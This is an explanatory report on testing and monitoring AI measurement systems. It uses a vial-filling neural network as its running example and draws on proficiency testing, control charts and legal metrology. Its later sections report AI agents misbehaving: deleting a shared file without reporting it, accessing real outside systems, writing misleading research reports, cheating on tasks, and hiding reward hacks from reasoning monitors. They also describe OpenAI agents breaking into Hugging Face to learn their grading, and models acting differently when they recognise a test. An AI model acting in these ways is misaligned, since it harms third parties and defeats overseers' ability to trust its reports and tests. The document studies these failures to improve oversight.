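Learned components are easier to test than human examiners in one respect, because many sites can run identical copies. If 100 plants use the same version of a network and each measures ten vials that no other plant receives, the organiser has 1,000 results for that network and will almost certainly see a failure that affects 1% of vials. To pool results this way, the organiser has to record which model and version each plant runs and send each plant different vials, since sending everyone the same ten would test the network on little more than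 ten cases.

### Declared and blind tests

*Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) compared *declared* tests, in which laboratories know which samples are the test, with *blind* tests, in which the samples look like ordinary work. Up to 42 certified laboratories received samples of the same blood both as a declared test and disguised as patients' blood. Results had to be within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10% of the target value, whichever was greater. In the declared test, 4.5% of the results were unacceptable, compared with 17.7% in the blind test.

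In the first phase of the study, 7 of 22 laboratories passed the declared test but got fewer than 80% of their blind results right, and two of the seven had gross discrepancies. Parsons and colleagues consider most of the differences clinically insignificant. That may be true, but an assessor who used the declared results to estimate the routine error rate would have been wrong by a factor of about four.

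A study of laboratories that measure lead in dust and paint suggests the same thing. In the US Environmental Protection Agency's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001), twelve customers hid test samples among those they sent to the laboratories. The laboratories had already analysed samples from the same batches in a declared round, and all their results had been acceptable. About 11% of the blind results (29) fell outside the limits from that round. The comparison is a little unfair because each laboratory had analysed only one declared sample of each type, so it had fewer chances to fail in that round. Most laboratories also had no bad blind results for a given type of sample.

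Some of the extreme values were reporting mistakes, which an organiser might have removed in a declared round. EPA also analysed the data with these values included, because the laboratories had sent them to customers, who would have used them to decide whether a building was contaminated.

People can improve a declared result without cheating. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* explains that a laboratory may analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although it analyses ordinary samples only once. Anecdotal reports also describe laboratories stopping other work and recalibrating their instruments when a test arrives. The people using a neural network can also try harder during a test, even though the network itself does not. If the first reading looks odd, a technician might wipe the test vial, wait for the foam to settle and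 take a second photograph.

### Houston's fake cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, has run a large blind quality control programme since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works. Staff in a separate quality division invent a case, with a name, an address and a real police case number. They prepare the evidence, such as blood with a known amount of alcohol, and send it through the police property room. Police officers let the staff submit requests in the officers' names. In 2018, the laboratory aimed for blind cases to make up about 5% of its workload.

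By the end of 2018, the division had submitted 973 cases and the analysts had completed 901, all satisfactorily. Analysts recognised 51 as tests. Sometimes the clue was handwriting too neat for a police officer. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and another analyst noticed that the fingerprints on a crowbar were in places where nobody would hold it. Anyone who identified a test got a Starbucks gift card, while a wrong guess cost one dollar. The scheme helped the division make better fakes, but it also made analysts more alert to the programme.

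With no failures in 901 cases, the laboratory can be 95% confident that its rate of unsatisfactory results is below about 0.3%, if the real cases resemble the fake ones and arrive in the same proportions. The bound does not apply to each department. The audio and video analysts had completed only four blind cases, and four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

"Satisfactory" also means something different in each department. For blood alcohol, the reported value's uncertainty range must include the target, much like an Eₙ test. The firearms standard is less strict. *Blind testing in firearms* also reports no unsatisfactory results, in 51 cases completed by June 2021, but examiners called about 40% of the comparisons inconclusive even though the bullets or cartridge cases had a definite right answer.

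The programme also found faults that a test of the analysis alone would have missed. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box that asked for fingerprints, and the drug analysis went ahead without them. The laboratory added a third person to look for the box. In another case, the analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The quality division had contaminated the sample, which shows that reference values also need checking.

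### The cars that recognised their test

Blind testing protects against people who behave differently during a test. Devices can also behave differently during a test, as the Volkswagen emissions scandal showed. American regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a published schedule of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected these tests from information such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

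In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment into three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, including a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the road test was not too hard to pass. Both Volkswagens met the standard on rollers in the laboratory, so more laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed the excess emissions, however accurate the instruments were.

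Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. In September 2015, after regulators refused to approve the next year's models, Volkswagen admitted what the software did. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

A neural network could behave this way without anyone intending it. If the test vials always have a white label and the production vials a blue one, the network may handle the two differently. Some general-purpose AI models can also detect when they are being tested. The most reliable protection, which worked on the road, is to let the device do its ordinary work and measure the result with something it cannot detect.

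### Outside tests of medical AI

Breast screening has come closest to giving AI the same outside test as people. Everyone who reads mammograms for the UK's National Health Service takes part in PERFORMS, a scheme that sends out sets of 60 difficult cases. *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023), a press release from the radiology society RSNA, describes a study in which a commercial AI system read two of these sets. It found 91% of the cancers and correctly cleared 77% of the other breasts. The 552 human readers averaged 90% and 76%.

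*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) extended this to ten sets and 1,258 readers. The AI recalled 88.7% of the breasts with cancer, compared with 87.5% for the average reader, a difference that could be due to chance. It correctly cleared 87.4% of the other breasts, compared with 79.2% for the average reader. The AI's maker, Lunit, funded the study but had no other involvement in it, according to the paper.

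Taib and colleagues also checked whether the AI had marked the cancer in the right place. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, its score fell from 0.942 to 0.929 when it had to locate the cancer as well as recall the right breast, and the readers' average fell from 0.878 to 0.851. A system that missed the tumour but recalled the breast because of a harmless shadow would get full marks if only the recall decision were scored.

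These were research studies on stored images, and more than a quarter of the breasts in the second one contained cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. Results from routine screening can be very different. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google system on about 116,000 past mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The system found 54% of the cancers and the first human reader found 44%. Both figures are far below those from PERFORMS, probably in large part because the follow-up also included cancers that nobody had detected at the time. The researchers then ran the system alongside ordinary work at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients. The incoming images differed enough to require a new threshold for recall, so a hospital that relied on the earlier results would have used the wrong threshold.

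In the United States, the American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry called Assess-AI. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the registry compares the performance of a hospital's AI with national benchmarks and with similar hospitals, and records the imaging equipment and software version. This can reveal when a product works worse at one hospital than elsewhere. But a comparison among users has the same weakness as a consensus value, because if a product misses the same kind of tumour everywhere, every hospital will look normal. ACR's other programme, ARCH-AI, recognises hospitals that attest to good practices, as AHRA's *ARCH-AI and Assess-AI* describes, which is useful but does not test the AI's results.

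Pathology and laboratory medicine have the organisations for such tests but have made less progress with AI. The College of American Pathologists, a leading provider of proficiency tests, recommends using its existing system to evaluate and monitor AI tools, according to the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026). ADLM, a professional association for laboratory medicine, similarly asks policymakers to build on existing quality frameworks rather than invent new ones in *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (2026). Mitchell's *The challenges of creating an EQA scheme for digital pathology* describes a UK scheme that was still in a pre-pilot phase.

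### Reference data for software

Metrologists can test an instrument's software separately from the instrument. Suppose a machine touches a metal cylinder at 100 points, and a program calculates the diameter from their coordinates. To test the program, an institute chooses a cylinder with a known diameter, constructs 100 points that fit it and sends only the points. The program's answer should match the known diameter within a stated limit. PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, offers test data sets for evaluation software through a service called TraCIM. Zeuner and Couvreur suggest that a verification scheme for AI in metrology might benefit from this service.

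For a neural network, the equivalent would be photographs of vials whose volumes the organiser had determined by weighing and kept secret. Such a test would be easy to repeat after every software update. However, a few well-chosen data sets can show whether the cylinder program is correct because its calculation has an exact mathematical definition. The network has no such definition, so success on 500 photographs is much weaker evidence. The test also leaves out the plant's own camera and lamp. Once the organiser has published the pictures, a vendor can train on them, so each round needs new ones.

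In 2025, Zeuner and Couvreur knew of no public initiative to qualify AI applications for measuring systems, so a plant that wants an outside test may have to arrange one itself. Each month, someone from a calibration laboratory could pick 25 vials at random from those the network has just accepted, weigh them, empty and dry them, and weigh them again. Because the vials are picked after the network has read them, neither the staff nor the software could have treated them differently. If 1% of the accepted vials were outside the limits, a year's sample of 300 would very probably include at least one of them, but if only 0.1% were, the chance would be 26%.

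## Detecting drift and controlling changes

The plant may fill several hundred thousand vials between the calibration laboratory's monthly visits. In that time the lamp can fade, somebody can knock the camera, and the vendor can install a new version of the network. The seventh condition requires the operator to notice such changes and reconsider whether the checks can still replace evaluation of the model.

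### Photographing the same vial every morning

Laboratories look for drift by measuring one stable sample repeatedly and plotting the results on a *control chart*. The plant could seal a vial containing 10.00 mL and photograph it every morning. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) procedure for setting the chart's limits, a laboratory calculates the standard deviation of at least 12 measurements made over a period such as a month. The *warning limits* lie two standard deviations from the expected value, and the *action limits* lie three.

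Suppose the standard deviation is 0.02 mL, slightly more than the repeatability of 0.015 mL because conditions vary from day to day. The warning limits are then 9.96 and 10.04 mL, and the action limits 9.94 and 10.06 mL. Staff take a closer look after a reading outside the warning limits, and stop the line after one outside the action limits. Even if nothing is wrong, about 27 readings in 10,000 will fall outside the action limits, according to Maghsoodloo's course notes. With one reading a day, that is about one false alarm a year.

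A check that gives so few false alarms is also slow to detect small shifts. Suppose a new lamp raises every reading by 0.02 mL, or one standard deviation. The readings now scatter around 10.02 mL, and each has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 10.06 mL. It takes an average of 1 / 0.0228, or about 44, readings for one to do so, which is more than six weeks. There is a 10% chance that the shift goes undetected for more than 100 days.

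The plant can probably tolerate this delay. A shift of 0.02 mL raises the risk for a vial at the lower acceptance limit from 2.3% to about 8%, but very few vials come near that limit. A shift of 0.09 mL, which would let underfilled vials through, has a 93% chance of triggering an alarm on the first morning. The plant can also calculate its control limits from the largest shift it can accept instead of from past readings. Nordtest's *Internal Quality Control* (2026), a handbook for laboratories, emphasizes such *target limits* more than earlier editions did.

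A plant that needs to find small shifts sooner can add rules, such as an alarm when two of three successive readings fall beyond the same warning limit. SigmaXL, a vendor of statistical software, calculates that a common set of eight rules finds a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 readings instead of 44. But the added rules also cause a false alarm every 88 readings instead of every 370.

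*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends charts that accumulate past readings instead. For example, the plant could add each reading's difference from 10.01 mL to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. It would raise an alarm when the total passes 0.10 mL, and keep a second total for low readings. This detects the 0.02 mL shift after about 10 readings on average, with a false alarm about once every 465 readings. The day the total was last zero shows roughly when the problem began, so the plant knows which batches to investigate.

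The balance needs its own chart, plotted from weighings of a standard weight instead of a vial. Otherwise the plant would be comparing the network with a balance that may itself have drifted.

### What the sealed vial cannot reveal

The sealed vial tests the camera, the lamp and the software, but always with the same clean piece of glass. Suppose the plant switches to a supplier whose vials have thinner walls, making them 1% wider inside but the same outside. The filling machine still delivers 10.00 mL, but the liquid stands lower and the network reads about 9.80 mL. The network still reads the sealed vial as 10.00 mL, so staff conclude that the network is fine and turn up the filling machine until the readings return to 10.00 mL. The vials now hold about 10.20 mL, and roughly half of them are overfilled.

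The chart was correct, but staff took it as evidence about vials it did not represent. OIV's *Harmonized recommendations for internal quality control in analysis laboratories* similarly exclude quality control of sampling, though they acknowledge that a result can be no better than the sample.

*Input monitoring* checks the ordinary inputs instead. The plant can record the brightness and sharpness of every picture and the apparent width of every vial, and compare them with those in the calibration pictures. A control chart of the daily averages would show a fading lamp or a new label. It would barely change with 50 foamy vials among 10,000, so the plant also needs limits for each picture. If the monitor sends the most unusual 1% to the balance, staff weigh only 100 vials per batch. If those include 45 of the 50 foamy vials, the other five would still go out, so the plant must measure the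 monitor's detection rate as it would for any other check.

In gas metering, a volume conversion device adjusts the measured volume for conditions such as pressure and temperature. According to WELMEC's *Risk-Based Approach to Software Examination* (2026), guidance from Europe's legal metrology authorities, the device stops adding to the converted total when it operates outside its approved range, and may count that gas separately. Draft Annex 22 would similarly have drug makers monitor whether inputs still resemble those the model was tested for.

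Input monitoring can raise an alarm before anyone has a reference value, but it can't show whether the change matters. A new label may be harmless, and the thinner glass, which matters a great deal, may not show up in the pictures at all. To detect the thinner glass, the plant has to compare the network's readings with the balance's on ordinary vials. If it weighs 20 vials from each batch, the balance's average will differ from the network's by about 0.20 mL, far more than chance could explain.

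### How the law treats an instrument that learns

The same problem is larger for shop scales and fuel pumps, because inspectors approve one design and manufacturers then sell thousands of copies. OIML's *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023), known as D 31, gives guidance for instruments whose software keeps learning after approval. It applies to *legally relevant* software, meaning software subject to legal control.

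D 31 distinguishes two kinds of parameters. *Type-specific* parameters have the same values in every instrument of a design, and the authorities fix them at approval. *Device-specific* parameters belong to a single instrument, such as the adjustment that makes one scale read correctly. A *dynamic module* is software, possibly using machine learning, whose behaviour depends on predefined device-specific parameters that may change during use.

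A *snapshot* is a static copy of such a module at one moment. It can include a neural network's structure, its weights and the history of its changes. In one of OIML's examples, a network's structure is fixed but its weights change from time to time. After each change, the instrument calculates a hash, a short code that would almost certainly be different if any weight were different, and records it in a protected log. The matching file of weights stays in the instrument, or in external storage if space is short, for as long as national law requires, so an inspector who doubts past readings can obtain the network that produced them.

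*The European Artificial Intelligence Act and Legal Metrology* (Thiel, 2025) explains that, under EU law, an instrument may change its device-specific parameters, even daily, without new certification as long as it documents the changes and they do not alter its function. If learning changes type-specific parameters or the model's structure, for example by adding a layer to a neural network, the manufacturer needs a new certificate. An individual instrument may not make such changes by itself.

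It is unclear how the rule applies to neural networks. OIML's *Fundamental vocabulary in artificial intelligence and machine learning* classes the weights of a deep-learning model as type-specific, whereas the example in D 31 lets them change in use. Both can be right if the vocabulary describes a frozen network copied into every instrument and D 31 describes one that learns on site. But then the same retraining could require a new certificate for one product and only a log entry for another.

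Treating new weights like the adjustment of a scale also understates their effect. Adjusting a scale by 0.2% changes every reading predictably, but new weights can improve the readings for clear glass and ruin those for amber. The log can prove that the network changed, but not that it still works. OIML acknowledges part of this problem. It notes that functional tests can cover only a snapshot, so examiners should try the module under different circumstances. It also has the manufacturer describe the algorithm, the training process and the training data, and explain how to verify instruments whose parameters have changed. Legal metrology therefore does not rely on surrounding checks alone for software that learns.

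D 31 offers two procedures for software that arrives from outside. After a *verified update*, nobody should use the instrument for legal purposes until an inspector has verified it again. A *traced update* needs no new verification, but it must not affect existing parameters. The instrument checks that the software comes from the certificate's owner and that nobody has altered it, then logs the old and new versions. If either check fails, the instrument keeps the old version or stops measuring.

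D 31 is guidance, and it has been tested on few instruments so far because legal metrology makes minimal use of AI, according to Thiel. OIML is already revising the document and posted a new committee draft on 19 October 2026.

### Keeping the AI away from the measurement

A manufacturer can avoid most of these questions through *software separation*. Suppose an electricity meter has an AI module that predicts next month's consumption. The certified software measures the electricity and passes the result to the AI module through a *protective interface*, which accepts a short list of commands and discards all others. The module can read the result but can't change it. Thiel points out that the AI can then adapt as needed without interfering with the certified measurement.

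This protects the electricity bill, but not a customer who relies on the prediction. It also doesn't help when the AI does the measuring. The vial network can't be separated from the fill volume it estimates, though the plant can prevent the network from altering the balance's limits or records.

For technical solutions, Thiel refers to an extension of WELMEC's older software guide. WELMEC's *Software Guide* (2026) has replaced the older guide's structure with three core requirements. The manufacturer must protect all software, parameters and data, make sure that any permitted change leaves sufficient evidence, and include specific information in that evidence if the change is not supposed to trigger a new verification. For a software change, this information includes at least the time, the old and new identification and, if available, the source. The examiner's checklist still covers separation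 by listing, among other threats, the possibility that other software could influence the protected parts. Manufacturers who have problems with the new guides can use the 2025 version for another 18 months.

Thiel expected D 31's rules on learning software to reach the WELMEC guides soon, and some have. An annex now covers dynamic modules, but only as advice to the groups that write rules for particular instruments. Under this advice, manufacturers would disclose alongside the result that such a module was used, and log the old value, new value and source of each parameter change. The annex leaves out the description of the training data requested in D 31.

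### Events that reopen the judgement

A plant outside legal metrology can write its own list of such events. Each event undermines different evidence, so the plant rarely has to repeat every check.

| Event | Example | What the plant does |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The vendor retrains the network for amber glass | Repeats the calibration and measures again how many of the network's errors the checks catch |
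| New input source | A different camera, lamp or glass supplier | Calibrates with vials from the new conditions |
| Altered check | Staff weigh 5 vials per batch instead of 20 | Recalculates how many bad vials get through |
| Changed use | The network moves to the line with a 0.05 mL tolerance | Starts again with the tolerable error |
| Failed check sample | The sealed vial reads 10.07 mL | Holds the affected batches and looks for the cause |

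If the plant has kept the pictures of its reference vials, it can start testing a new model version with little effort by running the old and new versions on the same files. Any difference in the results must come from the software. The stored pictures should include foam, droplets and wrong volumes, because the new version may differ only on those. Even if the results are good, the plant still needs new photographs, because the lamp and glass may have changed since the stored ones were taken last year.

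Frequent updates also make outside tests less informative. If the calibration laboratory weighs 300 vials a year and the vendor updates the network every month, each version gets only 25. Testing 25 vials has a 22% chance of revealing a failure that affects 1% of vials, compared with about 95% for all 300. The plant can't combine the results of the twelve versions, because the failure may exist in only one of them.

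### Models that change on somebody else's computer

All this assumes that the plant knows when the model changes. The plant may not know if the vendor runs the model on its own servers. In that setup, the plant's software sends a picture to the vendor and receives a volume. The software requests the model by a name such as "fill-reader-latest", and the vendor decides which version that name refers to. If the vendor switches the name to a new version, nothing on the plant's computers changes, so the plant's update log doesn't record the switch.

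An unchanged version number does not prove that the system is unchanged either. A vendor can keep the number and still change the image processing before the model, store the weights with less precision to save money, or send some requests to a smaller model. With a language model, the vendor can also alter the hidden instructions or the filters that screen answers. WELMEC's checklist covers the related risk that different versions of an instrument's software could carry the same identifier, but a customer has no inspector who can look at the vendor's servers.

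The user of a vendor's model has some control over changes to it. Many vendors offer dated versions that they promise not to alter, and a contract can require notice before the vendor withdraws a version. The user can keep its own instructions and settings constant, and record them with the time, the input, the output and any version identifier the vendor returns. These records help the user find out later which results a change affected, though they do not prevent the change. For a firmer guarantee, the user can run a downloadable model on its own computers and store a hash of the file.

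A user who can't do that should send the service a fixed set of test inputs every day. For the vial network, even a small unexplained difference on identical pictures suggests something has changed. Language models often vary their answers even when nothing has changed, which makes real changes harder to see. Suppose a user draws 200 questions a day from a large pool and the model normally gets 180 right. Chance alone gives the daily score a standard deviation of about 4, so the lower action limit is about 167. If an update reduces the average to 170, the model will still pass the daily check about two days out of three.

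### When it becomes cheaper to examine the model

A plant that weighs every vial has little reason to study the network. It has more reason when many production lines rely on the network, because each update means deciding again, for every line, whether the checks are enough.

Suppose, with invented figures, that repeating the tests takes 10 working days per line. The alternative is to spend 60 days examining the new version, its training data and its behaviour across all types of glass, and then 2 days confirming the results on each line. For n lines, the examination saves work if 60 + 2n is less than 10n, which means eight or more lines. It may be worthwhile with fewer lines if the harmful failures are too rare for tests on the line to reveal, or if the vendor, which has access to the training data, does the examination once for all its customers.

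The examination reduces testing only if it shows which conditions need to be tested. If it finds that only the training data for amber glass changed, the plant can concentrate on amber vials, but it still needs to run a few tests on clear ones because retraining can change how the network handles those too. If nobody can predict what the update affects, the plant still has to test every line for 10 days, on top of doing the examination. Keeping the old version may then be better.

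## Where general-purpose AI fails the conditions

The vial network does one task. Suppose the plant also subscribes to a large language model, which staff use to copy figures from suppliers' certificates, change the program that runs the balance, and get advice on doubtful batches. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda discussed by experts from 11 countries, calls AI systems general-purpose if they can do or adapt to a wide range of tasks. These include *agents*, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or acting on the web.

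The plant's manager could defend this model in the same way as the network: staff read its answers, tests run on its code, and the balance weighs the vials anyway. But each of the seven conditions is harder to meet for a general-purpose model. Two of the reasons rarely arise with ordinary instruments: the model may detect that it is being tested, and its training may have rewarded it for passing checks even when it was wrong.

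### Questions without a tolerance

The vial network estimates a volume, and the plant can specify the largest error it will accept. But if a supervisor asks the language model why yesterday's vials were underfilled, nobody can define the quantity being measured. A good answer might be a cause, a list of causes to rule out or a question about the pump, and no unit expresses how wrong an answer is. The range of inputs isn't fixed either, because the supervisor can type anything and attach any file.

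The plant can approve the language model for a few listed uses, but users can type any other question into the same chat window. Someone who gets good help with certificates may later ask about a dose. By contrast, putting the vial network to a new use would require a second production line.

Song and colleagues note that standard AI tests capture real-world complexity poorly, and that tests of an AI system's values can give very different results when simple details of the experiment change. Researchers also tend to test what they can easily score. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, recent evaluations of AI research skills cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. In its two case studies of open-ended research, agents did all the engineering on unpublished questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those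 questions rejected both results.

### Actions that cannot wait for a check

A person can check a model's text before it is used, but an agent that deletes a file or sends an order has already caused the effect by the time anyone reads the log. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the AI safety firm Gray Swan in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

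Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during tests of hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the safeguards of the released models, so the supposed lack of internet access was the main protection for outsiders.

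Anthropic found three of the cases afterwards by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search had overlooked some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case among them, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first stage flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is fairly good evidence that such cases were rare, but the second condition requires a check before the output takes effect, and the evidence came months too late for the owner of the system that Claude entered in January.

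An operator can meet that condition for selected actions by making the agent wait for approval before every deletion, payment or message. The operator then has to know which actions could do harm, and in these tests people misjudged this because they thought the agent couldn't affect anything real.

### Errors that are expensive to count

Measuring the share of errors a check catches requires knowing the right answers. Weighing a vial once is enough to get the right answer for it, but getting the right answer for a research result can take as much work as doing the research.

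*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that shows the difficulty. The research group Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better method for training language models. It compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. This fell to 15% after Epoch AI accounted for Sol's method slowing down training and excluded gains that broke the task's rules. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

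Both models' write-ups suggested success and reported gains that came from chance variation between training runs. The transcripts show that both models had recognised that doing this would inflate their scores, but Fable 5 mentioned it only in passing and Sol did not mention it. Both also made their methods look more original than they were. Owen and Bye found that the write-ups were not directly untrue. They misled by omission, so a reviewer who checked them sentence by sentence could have found little to correct. It is unclear whether the models cheated deliberately or were confused, but readers would be misled either way.

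Epoch AI's researchers noticed because they had the full records and a human result for comparison. A company that asks a model for a new method usually has no human result to compare against. Owen and Bye conclude that a human would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which would remove much of the benefit.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for misbehaviour by agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, so a user who counted every success as real would have been wrong about roughly one in six. About 25 of the 44 incidents METR analysed involved deception, and five included actions that could fool a user even on closer review. In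 the programming experiment described earlier, people missed most of the planted defects even though nobody had designed the agent's explanations to deceive them.

### When training rewards passing the check

Developers train language models partly through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, a grader (often a program) scores the attempt, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. If the grader accepts some wrong answers, training rewards those too, and the model can learn *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Balances don't have this problem because manufacturers don't adjust them millions of times to get their readings past inspectors.

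In an invented example, a model gives 100 wrong answers in every 1,000, and the check catches 90 of them. Training penalises the 90 that were caught and rewards the 10 that were missed. The model learns to answer 70 of the 90 correctly, but in the other 20 cases it learns to give wrong answers that pass the check. The operator sees rejections fall from 90 to zero and may well take this as an improvement, although 30 wrong answers now get through instead of 10. If engineers test the check by planting errors like the old ones, they will still measure a detection rate of 90%.

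Google saw a similar effect in a real training run. Its developers can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before its answer. In this run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well, as Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

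A monitor that read all of the reasoning could therefore have caught at most 88.8% of the hacks at the beginning and 63.6% at the end. If the number of hacks grew in line with the signs of hacking in the solutions, there were about 4.1 times as many unmentioned hacks at the end as at the beginning. Anyone who tracked only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

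The run was small and not part of any production model, and the signs in the solutions are only indirect evidence of hacking. But in a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

That policy protects one check, but developers still need some checks for training. They often grade code with automatic tests and chat answers by human approval. A customer who uses the same kinds of check may be relying on ones the model was trained to pass, and usually cannot find out whether they are. The plant's balance is safer in this respect because nobody has trained a language model to pass it.

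Models differ widely in how often they cheat. Faisal reports that in Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. A low score is still limited evidence, because the test has only 25 scenarios. Each variant is repeated five times, but repeats add little information about situations outside the test. Even if a model never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios, it might still cheat in up to 11% of similar ones.

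### Checks within the model's reach

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and AI judges tend to accept errors like their own. An agent that can use a computer may be able to access the check itself, which is a more direct link between the model and the check.

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) calls it the most prominent of several recent incidents. Foam can hide a short fill from a camera, but an agent can also look for the limits that a check uses, such as those stored in a balance. The operator therefore has to keep the grader, its records and the right answers out of the agent's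 reach, and test that separation as carefully as any other safeguard.

Operators also give up independence for convenience. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports that most people at leading AI companies now program entirely through AI systems and increasingly have these systems write the tests and check the code too. If the model has misunderstood a requirement, the tests it writes are likely to contain the same misunderstanding, so the code will pass them.

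### Estimates that depend on what counts as success

The fifth condition asks for reference values and a stated uncertainty. METR (2026) had trouble providing either when it estimated the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. The model had cheated on some of the tasks, and the result depended on how METR counted those attempts:

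| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The first interval contains neither of the other estimates. It covers the variation from testing on a limited number of tasks, but not the uncertainty about what counts as a success. In metrological terms, the measurand (the quantity being measured) is badly defined, and running the same tasks again would not help. Counting cheating as failure seems sensible to someone who wants honest work from the model, but it could badly mislead someone who wants to know what the model can do.

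The reference values also have to cover the range in which the model is used. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its own hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit for the model's capabilities without more hard tasks.

There is even less to calibrate against for the gravest risks. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but Cotra finds it hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on these tests. Song and colleagues call for a science of measuring AI risk, which would reduce the need for large safety margins, and describe it as an open research area.

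### Tests that the model may recognise

Volkswagen's cars recognised an emissions test from signals that programmers had chosen. A language model can learn such signals without anyone intending it, because its training data contain many descriptions of tests and its developers test it constantly. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83% and a human comparison group 92%. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work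 than on chats.

The researchers asked the models whether they were looking at a test. In ordinary use nobody asks, so a model that could recognise a test may never consider whether it is in one. Unprompted remarks are therefore a useful second measure. In an automated audit that Anthropic ran in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts. The share in which it recognised a test could be higher, because a model can do so without writing it down.

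*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, provides evidence that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests, and that part would disappear in real use. The researchers could not determine how much.

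Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates no longer describe the models people use. Developers still treat the problem as unsolved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon examines evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

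Evaluation awareness can greatly weaken a test that looks large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and an evaluator runs 300 test tasks. If the model recognised none of them, the chance of seeing a failure would be 99.8%. If it recognised 90% of them, only 30 could reveal a failure, and the chance would fall to 45%. The evaluator would also estimate a failure rate of about 0.2% on average, a tenth of the true rate. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

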